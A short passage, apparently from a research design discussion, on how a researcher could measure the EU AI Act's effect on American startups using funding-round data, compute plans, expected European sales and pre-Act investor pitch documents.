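The AI Act also covers American startups that sell in Europe, so the researcher would need a measure of exposure like Frey and Presidente's, but based on each startup's own sales plans rather than an industry average. The researcher would need the date, size and investors of each funding round, whether the startup planned to train its own model, how much compute it expected to use, and what share of its sales it expected from Europe. Business databases such as Crunchbase have much of the data on funding rounds. The plans are in the documents that startups show to investors, and the researcher would need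 versions written before anyone knew what the AI Act would require, including those from startups that never got funded.
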